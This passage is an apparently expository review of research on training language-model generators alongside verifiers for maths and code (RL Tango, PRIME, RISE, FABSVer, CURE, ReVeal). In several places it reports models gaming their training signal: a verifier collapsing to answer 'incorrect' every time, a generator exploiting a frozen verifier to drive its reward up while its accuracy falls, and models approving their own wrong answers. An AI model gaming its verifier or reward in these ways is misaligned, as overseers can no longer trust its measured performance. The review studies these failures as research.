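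The opponent had to be neither too weak nor too strong. After the first round, the updated generator fooled the updated critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games reduced the critic's accuracy to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues got a better result by pairing the updated generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

A model told to make a mistake does not always make one, so Chen and colleagues labeled each rewritten step by having another model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the new one. They kept the pair only if the original led to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the new step never did. Only 21.5% of the first generator's attempts and 33.6% of the last generator's made the solver fail. Without this check, the critic would have learned to reject many steps that were harmless or even correct.

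An adversary can therefore supply errors that a verifier would rarely meet by chance, but something else has to establish that they are errors. SPC uses the known final answer, along with human step labels that help prepare both models before the game. OpenAI's experiment uses an answer key, which counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where known answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They suggest that legibility learned on problems with answers might carry over to problems without them, but they did not test this.

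## RL Tango: two separate models trained in turn

An answer key can show that a solution is wrong but not where it went wrong. Ordinary GRPO therefore gives every word of a solution the same advantage, so it penalizes correct early steps as much as the mistake that made the answer wrong. A *process reward model*, a verifier that scores each step, could be more precise, but training one usually requires people to label steps, which is expensive.

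In *RL Tango*, Kaiwen Zha and colleagues at MIT try to score each step of a solution without using step labels for training. They train two language models by reinforcement learning, and neither is trained to deceive the other. The generator writes solutions in separate steps. The verifier critiques each step, marks it correct or incorrect, and then gives an overall verdict.

The generator starts as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The verifier starts as Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size that is weaker at mathematics but can read longer texts. The two models share no weights. The verifier first trains alone for 40 steps to learn the format and reach a reasonable accuracy. After that, it gets one update for every three generator updates, always on solutions from the current generator.

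### What each model earns

The generator earns 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. In a solution with $K$ steps, it also earns $1/K$ for each step the verifier approves and $-1/K$ for each step the verifier rejects. The step rewards add up to between −1 and 1, so a solution doesn't earn more just by having more steps.

Training turns these into two advantages. The outcome advantage is the usual GRPO one, calculated over five solutions to the same problem. For the step advantage, training normalises the step rewards from all five solutions together, then gives each word the sum for its own step and all later ones. The two are then blended:

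$$A = (1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,A_{\text{step}}$$

With GRPO, the weight $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and decays towards 0.001, so the verifier has the most influence early on and the generator gains less from exploiting it later.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a group has only two solutions, each with four steps. One is correct and the verifier approves all of it. The other is wrong, and the verifier rejects its third and fourth steps. Of the eight step rewards, six are 0.25 and two are −0.25, which become 0.58 and −1.73 after normalisation. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the blended advantages are:

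| Step | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | −1.13 |
| 2 | 1.07 | −1.19 |
| 3 | 1.02 | −1.25 |
| 4 | 0.96 | −1.07 |

Without the verifier, every entry would be 1 or −1. With it, the largest penalty falls on the third step, where the error begins. The differences are small here, but longer solutions have more terms in the sum, so the verifier can have a larger effect. Its effect is largest when all five solutions are wrong, because the outcome advantages are then all zero and the whole update depends on the verifier's step judgments.

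The verifier gets a reward of 1 if its overall verdict agrees with the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the format. It gets no reward for judging individual steps correctly.

### The always-incorrect collapse

Early in training, most of the generator's solutions are wrong. If 10 out of 100 are correct, a verifier that always answers "incorrect" is right 90% of the time without checking anything. Zha and colleagues found that a verifier trained with ordinary GRPO quickly began to do this.

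GRPO makes the collapse hard to reverse. Each update pushes the verifier towards "incorrect" on 90 solutions and towards "correct" on only 10, so its overall bias shifts towards "incorrect". Once all the sampled verdicts on a solution are "incorrect", they all earn the same reward for correctness. Their advantages are then zero apart from differences in format, so the updates no longer correct the verifier's bias. Its step judgments also become useless to the generator.

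To reduce this imbalance, Tango multiplies the verifier's advantages by a weight inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions in each class. With 10 correct and 90 wrong solutions, the weights are proportional to $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.316$ and $1/\sqrt{90} \approx 0.105$, so each correct solution counts three times as much as a wrong one. The wrong solutions then outweigh the correct ones by 90 to 30 instead of 90 to 10. Weights proportional to $1/n$ would balance the classes completely, but each correct solution would then count nine times as much as a wrong one, so a few examples would have a large effect on the update. Tango bases the weights on a running average of the counts, so they adjust as the generator improves.

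*CoVerRL* (2026), which trains without answer keys, describes the same collapse and prevents it by using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The opposite collapse, in which the verifier approves everything, is a greater risk when both roles share weights. Tango's verifier is a separate model and gains nothing when the generator's reward rises.

### Results and their baselines

After 200 generator updates, Tango scored much higher on all five mathematics benchmarks than GRPO with the answer key alone. The figures are percentages of problems solved at the first attempt.

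| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | GRPO with Tango |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 66.6 | 74.6 | 81.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 27.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.1 | 36.9 | 43.9 |
| Average | 25.8 | 37.0 | 46.1 |

The average rose by 9.1 points, a relative gain of 24.6%. Zha and colleagues also tried Tango with two other reinforcement learning algorithms, and their headline figure of 25.5% is the average relative gain across all three. The doubling on AIME 2025 amounts to only three more problems solved, from three to six out of 30. On four tests of logic, code, common sense and table reading, the average rose from 57.6% to 61.1%.

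Tango matched GRPO's 200-update result after 60 generator updates, but this count leaves out the verifier's computation. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked in *STRIDE* whether that extra computation could explain Tango's gain. On their hardware, Tango took 40 hours and GRPO took 32. When they ran GRPO for 40 hours too, it scored 74.4% on MATH-500 with more updates and 75.2% with larger batches, so the extra computation explains very little of the difference.

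The choice of model seems to matter much more. When Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B for both roles, GRPO averaged 32.3% on the mathematics benchmarks and Tango 33.5%. Scores varied by about two points between runs, so this difference could be due to chance. Outside mathematics, the two methods had the same average. The result is a reason not to expect a 25% gain in general, although Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and Tango's settings may suit Qwen better than Llama.

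### Can verdicts teach a verifier to judge steps?

On ProcessBench, a verifier has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, and isn't comparable with the earlier accuracy figures for SPC. Tango's verifier scored 43.9, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned version of its starting model. The best process reward model of similar size in the comparison, Skywork-PRM-7B, scored 42.1. Skywork was better than Tango's verifier on the two easier sets of problems and much worse on the two harder ones.

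Zha and colleagues also tracked the verifier's step judgments during training. This requires a true label for every step, so they used a simple task that a program can label, in which the model joins the last letters of a list of words, one word per step. The verifier improved at judging both steps and whole solutions, although it was rewarded for correctness only on its overall verdicts.

However, the step judgments and the final verdict are only loosely linked. In one of the paper's examples from this task, the verifier correctly flags the wrong letters taken from "overflown" and "forgotten", then gives the overall verdict "correct". In another, the generator has to count the integers for which an expression is a real number, and it answers 1,000 instead of 901. The verifier rejects this solution and earns the full reward for correctness, but its criticism confuses ranges of $\log n$ with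 ranges of $n$ and wrongly objects to counting $n = 1$. Because this reward depends on whether the verdict matches the answer key, the key affects the step judgments only indirectly, insofar as good ones tend to lead to correct verdicts.

This indirect effect can be strong under the right conditions. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained only a verifier, using 3,200 existing solutions labelled correct or incorrect as a whole. Like Tango's verifier, it judged each step but was rewarded only for its overall verdict. Their best model, with 4 billion parameters, improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, above GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude 4.7 Opus (79.3), which had no special training for the task. A second verifier, trained the same way from an instruct model of the same size and generation, scored 77.7. Two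 annotators checked 60 of this second verifier's judgments. It had located the first error correctly in 47 cases and also explained it correctly in 38.

Two control experiments suggest that the gain came from practice at checking. Training the same instruct model to solve problems barely changed its ProcessBench score, which went from 63.8 to 62.8. Training it to give labels without first writing out its reasoning raised the score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it did so.

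Fan and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \ge H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning $Z$ adds about the true step labels $Y$ beyond what the model's initial reading $R$ contains. On the right, $H(D\mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome $D$ after that initial reading. The next term is the uncertainty corresponding to the verdicts' error rate $P_e$, and the last is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known. If $H(D\mid R)$ is 0.9 bits, the verdicts are wrong 5% of the time (0.29 bits), and the last term is 0.1 bits, the reasoning must add at least 0.51 bits of information about the step labels.

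This is a weak guarantee. The outcome is either correct or incorrect, so the right side cannot exceed one bit. One bit is enough to tell whether a solution contains an error, but locating the error among eight equally likely steps takes three more bits. The bound helps explain why a verifier would examine the steps, but not why it would correctly locate the error.

Fan and colleagues found in one run that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts on solutions kept improving, while its judgments of individual steps peaked early and then got worse. They suspect that the model found a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was wrong without working out where. Tango's verifier starts from the base version of the same model, so it may be vulnerable to the same problem.

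Zhang and colleagues use the verifier's step judgments to guide new attempts, not as rewards. Their generator reads the verifier's criticism, tries again from the first flagged step or an earlier one, and is rewarded only for the new attempt's final answer. A mistaken criticism can waste an attempt, but it can't directly reward a wrong step. This method scored 84.6% on MATH-500, and adding step rewards lowered the score to 82.6%.

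### PRIME: step scores from supervised learning

PRIME, which came out three months before Tango, also learns step scores from final answers alone. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use a verifier that writes nothing. It starts as a copy of the generator and scores each word-piece $y_t$ by comparing two probabilities:

$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

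Here $\pi_\phi$ is the verifier's probability for the word-piece given the preceding text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model's probability for it, and $\beta$ is 0.05. If the verifier gives it 50% and the reference model 25%, the score is 0.05 × 0.69 ≈ 0.035. A solution's total score is the sum of its word-piece scores. Supervised learning raises this total for solutions with the right answer and lowers it for the others, and the word-piece scores are learned as a result. The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), in which adding step labels to the training data didn't improve results further.

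PRIME grades each batch of solutions against an answer key to train the generator, then uses the same grades to update the verifier. After 240 updates, the generator averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% when trained on final answers alone.

Zha and colleagues trained PRIME with the same data and base model as Tango, and Tango did better on every mathematics benchmark. They credit the verifier's written reasoning, its training by reinforcement learning, and the randomness of its sampled judgments, which they think makes the verifier harder to exploit. Their comparison changes all three at once, so it can't separate their effects. Fan and colleagues provide some evidence that the first two matter. They trained two verifiers from the same 4-billion-parameter instruct model. The PRIME-style verifier scored 41.5 on ProcessBench with 197,000 training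 solutions, while their reasoning verifier scored 77.7 with 3,200.

### Do the two models really improve each other?

Zha and colleagues tested this claim on the last-letter task by freezing one model at a time. With the verifier frozen, the generator made no progress for the first 20 updates and ended up worse than with plain GRPO. But the frozen verifier was the initial one, which had trained for only a few dozen steps, mainly to learn the format. The experiment shows that a bad verifier does harm. To show that co-training is better than a good fixed verifier, they would have needed to freeze a good one, such as Tango's final verifier, and train a new generator with it.

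PRIME comes closer to that test. Cui and colleagues first trained a verifier on 500,000 additional solutions from other models, then either froze it or kept updating it. The frozen verifier lost accuracy, as described above, and the generator trained with it did worse than the one trained with the updated verifier. Surprisingly, a verifier that skipped this initial training did better than either. Learning from the current generator's solutions apparently helped more than initial training on other models' solutions.

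*Cooper* (2025) shows that a frozen verifier can fail badly. Around step 120, the generator's training reward jumped to nearly 1 while its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58% to below 52%. With a verifier that kept learning, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), freezing the verifier lowered results on all five benchmarks, and the frozen verifier's error rate rose as the generator changed. Similarly, in *V1*, where a single model both generates and verifies, the model learned to verify better from its current solutions than from a set collected before training.

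Zhang and colleagues froze verifiers at different points in training. The generator did better the later they froze the verifier, and best when they never froze it. This result still doesn't separate the two explanations, because a verifier frozen early has also had less training.

A good frozen verifier can help for a while. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), after ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving the generator, one further round of training with feedback from a frozen verifier raised its first-attempt accuracy from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on a somewhat easier set. A trained verifier can therefore be useful without co-training, though the results from PRIME and Cooper suggest that a frozen one needs replacing before the generator has changed too much.

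There is less evidence that the verifier needs an improving generator. On the last-letter task, a verifier trained with a frozen generator soon stopped improving, which Zha and colleagues attribute to a lack of new kinds of solution. But Fan and colleagues trained a verifier on a fixed set of solutions, and it scored almost twice as high as Tango's on ProcessBench. Their verifier started from a newer and stronger model, so we can't tell from the scores which training method is better. Still, its score shows that a verifier can become good at judging steps without a generator training beside it.

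## One model rewarded for solving and for judging its own answers

RISE, a method from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, trains one model to solve problems and judge its own answers, whereas RL Tango trains two separate models. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) designed it to address models that appear to check their work without really doing so. In one of their examples, the task is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. A model trained only to solve problems answers 222, then "verifies" this by correctly noting that 222 is divisible by 2 and 3. But a multiple of 30 must also be divisible by 5, so the answer is 2220.

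RISE begins each round like ordinary RLVR. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a rule grades them. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −0.5, and a solution without a properly marked final answer −1. Some of these solutions then go into new prompts, which state the scoring rule and ask the model to critique the solution and predict its score. The same rule grades the prediction. For example, if a solution gives the wrong answer 222, the model earns 1 for predicting −0.5 and −0.5 for predicting 1. A single update then trains the same weights on both the solutions and the judgments.

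The reward for a solution depends only on the answer key, whatever verdict the model later gives. The model therefore only loses reward by approving its own wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models of three sizes on 8,523 of the harder competition problems in the MATH dataset. They used one judging prompt for every eight solving prompts. The figures below are average percentages over five mathematics benchmarks, and each model judges its own solutions.

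| Parameters | Solving: solve-only training | Solving: RISE | Judging: solve-only training | Judging: RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 |
| 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 |

The model's judging improved greatly, but its solving improved by only about one point or less. Training on more judging prompts, up to one per solving prompt, kept improving judging but had no consistent effect on solving.

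Liu and colleagues also tried an offline version, in which the same number of solutions to judge came from a finished solve-only model instead of the model in training. The resulting model solved problems about as well but judged solutions much less accurately. This supports using on-policy data, although the offline solutions probably contained a different share of correct answers, which alone could have taught the model to approve too often or too rarely.

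The better judging had only a small practical benefit. When the models answered each question four times and voted, weighting the votes by each model's own verdicts added 0.2 points at 3 billion parameters and 1.9 at 7 billion.

### What a high verification accuracy can hide

On AIME 2024, a difficult competition, the smallest RISE model solves 2.9% of the problems and judges its own solutions with 85.0% accuracy. A verifier that rejected every solution would be more accurate, at about 97%.

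Suppose the model judges 1,000 of these solutions, 29 of them correct, and simply approves or rejects each one. At 85% accuracy, it gets 850 verdicts right, but the share of its approvals that are correct can be anywhere from 0% to 16%. In the best case, it approves all 29 correct solutions and 150 of the 971 wrong ones, so 29 of its 179 approvals are correct. In the worst case, it rejects all 29 correct solutions and approves 121 wrong ones, so none of its approvals are correct.

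Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, propose a more useful measure. If a model keeps trying until its verifier approves a solution, its accuracy approaches the verifier's *precision*, the share of approved solutions that are correct. They therefore define

$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{precision} - \text{solver accuracy}$$

In the example, the gain is between −2.9 and 13.3 points. The verifier that rejects everything is more accurate but never approves an answer, so it is useless for choosing one. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models, none specially trained to verify, and found the smallest gains when models judged their own solutions.

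Base rates also affect how to interpret RISE's main result. At 1.5 billion parameters, rejecting every solution would give an average judging accuracy of about 75.6%, slightly above RISE's 74.5%. The solve-only model's 26.8% is close to its solving rate of 24.0%, as if it approved nearly everything. Much of the improvement could therefore come from learning to reject most solutions to hard problems. But on MATH-500, the model solves about half the problems, so neither approving nor rejecting everything would score well. Judging accuracy there still rose from 54.1% to 75.9%, which must reflect a real ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

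Stronger models can have the same weakness. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two reasoning models each judge 64 of their own solutions to a hard olympiad problem. QwQ-32B approved 55, of which 2 were correct. DeepSeek-R1 approved 39, of which 10 were correct, and Feng and colleagues cite its higher precision as a sign that stronger solvers judge themselves more reliably. However, DeepSeek-R1 had also solved the problem more often, 19 times to QwQ-32B's 3. For both models, an approved solution was slightly less likely to be correct than one picked at random (3.6% against 4.7% for QwQ-32B, and 25.6% against 29.7% for DeepSeek-R1). These figures come from a single olympiad problem. Over whole benchmarks, choosing answers by self-verification usually matched or beat majority voting.

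### Training on one skill at a time

RISE always trains both solving and judging, so its results can't show how much training in one carries over to the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps on only one of the two skills. The solve-only models were rewarded for correct answers. The judge-only models also wrote solutions to judge, but their reward depended only on their verdicts.

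At each training step, a judge-only model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and these were labelled using the answer key. The training procedure discarded malformed solutions and any problem the model had failed every time. It then selected 128 solutions, half correct and half wrong, from a varied set of problems. With this balance, always giving the same verdict earns only half the possible reward. Tango reweights its examples for the same reason.

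Chen and colleagues tested how accurately models judged another model's solutions. At 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 45.58% to 45.95% with solve-only training and to 62.31% with judge-only training. At 3 billion, it fell from 59.82% to 55.19% with solve-only training but rose to 65.69% with judge-only training. At 7 billion, solve-only training helped almost as much as judge-only training, with accuracy rising from 64.46% to 68.84% and 69.50% respectively. These are also plain accuracies, so some of the changes may only reflect how often a model labels solutions "correct".

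Judge-only training had a surprisingly large effect on solving. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was within 1.5 points of solve-only training at every model size, and the solutions were 24% shorter at 1.5 billion parameters and 74% shorter at 7 billion. The accuracy gap was larger on some individual benchmarks. At 7 billion, the judge-only model was better on MATH-500 (74.7% against 70.9%) but much worse on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%).

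Solve-only training may also have been a weak baseline. On MATH-500, with voting over 32 answers, the smallest model scored 52.2% untrained, 54.2% after solve-only training and 55.2% after judge-only training. Liu and colleagues measured the untrained 7-billion-parameter model at 73.8% on MATH-500, above the 70.9% that Chen and colleagues report after solve-only training, though the two groups used different test settings, so this comparison is rough. Chen and colleagues also selected the examples for judge-only training from a pool eight times larger than needed, and they describe no such selection for solve-only training.

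A similar asymmetry appears in models that work with images. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B only to choose the better of two responses, using 40,000 comparisons labelled by people or GPT models. Its average score on other tasks rose by about 3 points, a relative gain of 5.7%. Other groups had trained four models from the same base to solve problems, and all four became worse at judging, with average scores of 32.3 to 59.8 compared with the base model's 61.3.

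The evidence that solving does not teach judging is less consistent. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only to solve problems, and its F1 score on ProcessBench also rose, often before its solving accuracy did. A verifier that always approves has an F1 score of zero, so base rates can't explain the rise. But Fan and colleagues, in the control experiment described earlier, found almost no change after similar training. Feng and colleagues started from a base model and Fan and colleagues from an instruction-tuned one, so part of the rise may come from the base model learning to follow the judging instructions. I think solving practice sometimes improves judging, depending on the model, but is an unreliable way to get a good verifier.

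### Why judging might improve solving

The simplest explanation is that judging often includes solving. *S2R* (2025), which trains models to check and correct themselves, reports that existing models tend to verify an answer by solving the problem again and comparing results. A model that practises judging this way also practises solving, and its reward depends on getting the second solution right. Solving the problem again would also limit the model as a verifier, since it will approve a wrong answer if it repeats its original mistake.

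Re-solving can't be the whole explanation, because practice at judging changes how models solve problems even when they write no reasoning before the verdict. In *VeriThinker*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to respond to solutions with one of two fixed sentences, one for correct solutions and one for wrong ones. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to MATH-500 problems averaged 2,125 tokens, down from 3,790, and its accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.8%. The training had much the same effect when the two sentences were swapped or replaced with "North" and "South". Training on random labels did not shorten the solutions, so the model had to learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

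They suggest that such a model knows better when to recheck its work. To test this, they cut off solutions just before the first "Wait", a word that often begins a recheck. After training, the model was much less likely to write "Wait" when the preceding steps were correct, and about 1% more likely to write it when they inserted an error such as 3 × 7 = 27. This is good evidence for why the solutions get shorter, but it doesn't explain a large gain in accuracy.

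To test error correction more directly, Chen, Wang and colleagues inserted mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and had models continue from there. The judge-only model reached the right answer significantly more often than the untrained model, while solve-only training helped only slightly.

### Combining the two

Chen, Wang and colleagues tried two ways of adding judging to ordinary training. In the first, a model spends 400 steps on judging and then 600 on solving. In the second, it alternates between a few steps of solving and a phase of judging the solutions it has just written. They compared both methods with mixed training, in which every step includes solving and judging, as in RISE. The table gives average solving accuracy in percent.

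| Parameters | Solve only | Judge only | Mixed | Judge, then solve | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 38.7 | 40.3 |

Alternating between training on solving and training on judging beat training on solving alone by 0.9 to 2.5 points, but at 3 billion parameters it was no better than training on judging alone. The extra judging also requires more computation.

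Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, reduce that cost by having the model write its solution and verdict in one output, much as DeepSeekMath-V2 does with proofs. Training took 51–71% as long as RISE. A single reward covers both parts:

| | Verdict: "correct" | Verdict: "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Solution is correct | 1 | 0.5 |
| Solution is wrong | 0 | 0.25 |

These numbers favour lenient verdicts. If a solution has probability $p$ of being correct, the verdict "correct" earns $p$ on average, and "incorrect" earns $0.5p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.25p$. "Correct" earns more whenever $p$ is above one third. A model that is 40% sure of its answer earns 0.40 on average by calling it correct and 0.35 by calling it incorrect. In RISE, which rewards verdicts separately, the threshold is one half.

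Pan and colleagues observed that early in training, their models judged nearly all of their own solutions correct. The judging reward still rose, because more of the solutions were correct. The models began to identify their own errors only when their solving improved more slowly.

They also found that progress slowed as the model moved away from its starting point, which the KL term penalises. They therefore made the current model the new reference point every four passes through the data, and give this bound as the reason:

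$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \le \text{KL} + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r}]$$

The left side is the model's average reward, and the last term depends only on the reference model. If the KL term stops growing, so does the limit on the reward. But the reward here can never exceed 1, so the bound doesn't restrict it once the KL term reaches 1. Their experiment is better evidence. The resets improved average solving accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points and judging accuracy by 1.7 to 6.2.

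FABSVer's judging accuracy falls as the models get larger, although Pan and colleagues describe larger models as better self-verifiers. Base rates can reconcile these claims. The "fixed verdict" columns below show the accuracy a verifier would get by giving every solution on a benchmark the same verdict, whichever is right more often. I calculated them from the published solving rates.

| Parameters | RISE | Fixed verdict | FABSVer | Fixed verdict |
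|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.5 | 77.4 | 79.8 | 76.1 |
| 3 billion | 74.3 | 72.2 | 77.0 | 73.1 |
| 7 billion | 69.2 | 69.4 | 73.7 | 68.1 |

FABSVer's lead over a fixed verdict grows from 3.7 to 5.6 points as the models get larger, while RISE is ahead only at 3 billion parameters. Comparing the two methods is not entirely fair, because Pan and colleagues first trained their two smaller models on 5,000 correct solutions from the 7-billion-parameter model's training run.

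*V1* avoids fixed verdicts by having the model rate two of its own solutions side by side. Equal ratings don't help to choose between a correct solution and a wrong one. *V1* argues that separate scores lack a common scale, so a model may score a plausible wrong solution higher than a correct one it sees at another time. When models chose among several of their own answers, training with paired ratings improved results by 7–9% over both solve-only training and joint training with separate scores.

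## Programs and tests written by models trained together

A verifier can judge a computer program directly, or it can write a *unit test*, which is an input paired with the output that a correct program should give. A computer then runs the program on that input and compares the two outputs. Writing a test is often easier than writing the program, because the verifier can choose a small input and work out the correct output without running any code.

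Running a program establishes its actual output, but the verifier writes the expected output and may get it wrong. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. For [5, 5, 3], the right answer is 3. If the verifier overlooks the word "distinct", it will give 5 as the expected output, and a correct program will fail the test.

### CURE: rewarding tests that separate good programs from bad

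*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write both programs and tests. The method, CURE, has the model write 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem, then runs every program on every test. Each problem also comes with some trusted tests. A program earns a point for each trusted test it passes and counts as correct only if it passes them all.

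In a made-up example with five programs, A and B are correct. C sorts the list and returns the second-to-last item, D returns the second item in the original list, and E returns the largest number.

| Test | A and B | C | D | E | Test's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] → 2 | pass | pass | pass | fail | 1 |
| [5, 5, 3] → 3 | pass | fail | fail | fail | 3 |
| [5, 5, 3] → 5 | fail | pass | pass | pass | −3 |
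| [4, 1, 2] → 3 | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 |

If all the correct programs pass a test, the test earns a point for each wrong program that fails it. If any correct program fails the test, the test loses a point for each wrong program that passes it.

This rule follows from how the model uses its tests after training, when it submits whichever of its programs passes the most of them. Consider one correct and one wrong program. A test is valid with probability $p_u$. The correct program passes every valid test, and the wrong one passes with probability $p_{01}$. On an invalid test, CURE assumes that the correct program fails, while the wrong one passes with probability $p_{00}$. The correct program's average lead per test is therefore

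$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

Adding tests makes the correct program more likely to win if $\mu$ is positive, and the wrong one more likely to win if $\mu$ is negative. With $p_u$ = 0.6, $p_{01}$ = 0.4 and $p_{00}$ = 0.1, the lead is 0.32 per test, and the correct program wins about 98% of the time with 16 tests. This calculation assumes that the tests go wrong independently.

To reward a single test, CURE estimates $\mu$ from that test's row in the table. If all the correct programs pass the test, CURE sets $p_u$ to 1, and $\mu$ becomes the share of wrong programs that fail. Otherwise it sets $p_u$ to 0, and $\mu$ becomes minus the share of wrong programs that pass. Multiplying $\mu$ by the number of wrong programs, three in the example, gives the rewards in the table.

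A simpler rule would give a reward of 1 to any test that all the correct programs pass, but it would reward the first two tests in the table equally. When Wang and colleagues tried this rule, wrong programs passed 42.2% of valid tests and 14.7% of invalid ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's rule.

CURE needs no reference solutions, but it still depends on the trusted tests. It uses them to set each program's reward and to determine which programs count as correct when it rewards the model's own tests. Lacking reference solutions is a disadvantage on hard problems, because if all 16 programs are wrong, the table doesn't show whether a test is demanding or invalid.

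After training on 4,500 competition problems, the model wrote valid tests much more often. These percentages are averages over five benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Valid tests | Problems solved, one program | Problems solved, best of 16 by own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 27.3 | 30.2 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 60.0 | 34.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before | 40.2 | 35.8 | 45.2 |
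| Qwen2.5-14B, after | 82.9 | 42.1 | 53.8 |

The generation–verification gap grew from 6.3 to 11.3 points in the smaller model and from 9.4 to 11.7 in the larger one, even though both became better at writing programs.

### ReVeal: testing and revising over several turns

*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to write a program, test it and try again. The model writes the program and some tests for it, a Python interpreter runs them, and the model reads the results before its next attempt. Training allows up to three of these rounds, called turns. CURE's model, by contrast, writes its tests without seeing any of the programs, and it doesn't revise a program that fails.

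ReVeal uses more ground truth than CURE. During training, the interpreter runs the model's program only on tests that agree with a reference solution, and the reward for testing is the share that agree. Trusted tests then measure the program's pass rate. When the model revises the program, the change in this pass rate is the reward for both the revision and the tests that led to it. The whole attempt also earns up to six points, five of them for the final pass rate.

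Suppose the first program passes 40% of the trusted tests, four of the model's own five tests are valid, and the second program passes 70% of the trusted tests. Apart from the reward for the whole attempt, the first program earns 0.4, the tests earn 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and the second program earns 0.3. None of the 0.8 goes to the first program. Reinforcement learning normally credits each word with all the rewards that come after it, and under that rule the model could earn reward for a trivial program by following it with good tests.

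ReVeal gives every valid test the same direct reward, whether or not it could catch a mistake. It encourages tests that can catch mistakes only by rewarding improvement in the next program, whereas CURE rewards those tests directly.

Jin and colleagues used ReVeal to train a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on LiveCodeBench V6, a set of recent programming problems. The model solved 34.8% after one turn, 36.7% after three and 38.7% after 25. It kept improving past the three turns it had trained on, though the last 22 turns added only two points. The same starting model solved 32.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning with a single attempt per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the ReVeal model solved 33.6% after 25 turns, compared with 21.0% for ordinary training.

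After training, no reference solution is available to remove invalid tests, so these gains depend on the model's own accuracy. The share of its tests that were valid rose from about 50% early in training to nearly 88%. On both benchmarks, the model's revisions fixed some wrong programs without breaking any correct ones.

To separate the two skills, Jin and colleagues paired the trained model with the untrained one, using one to write programs and the other to test them. The table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved.

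| Writes programs | Writes tests | After 1 turn | After 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 28.4 | 31.8 |
| Untrained | Trained | 29.0 | 33.8 |
| Trained | Untrained | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Trained | Trained | 34.8 | 37.7 |

The trained verifier helps, but at eight turns it adds only 0.9 points when the generator is also trained. The trained generator accounts for most of the improvement, although Jin and colleagues argue that training the verifier is the key to improving over many turns. But the generator learned in the same run as the verifier, so practice at testing may have contributed to its skill.

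### V1: comparing two programs

The verifier in *V1* reads the model's own programs in pairs and scores each from 1 to 10. Trusted tests provide the labels during training, but after training the verifier chooses an answer without running any code.

Reading a program can reveal problems that small tests miss. In one example, an untrained model rated 16 programs separately, gave 12 of them full marks and chose one that was too slow for large inputs. When it compared the programs in pairs, it chose one that used a faster method.

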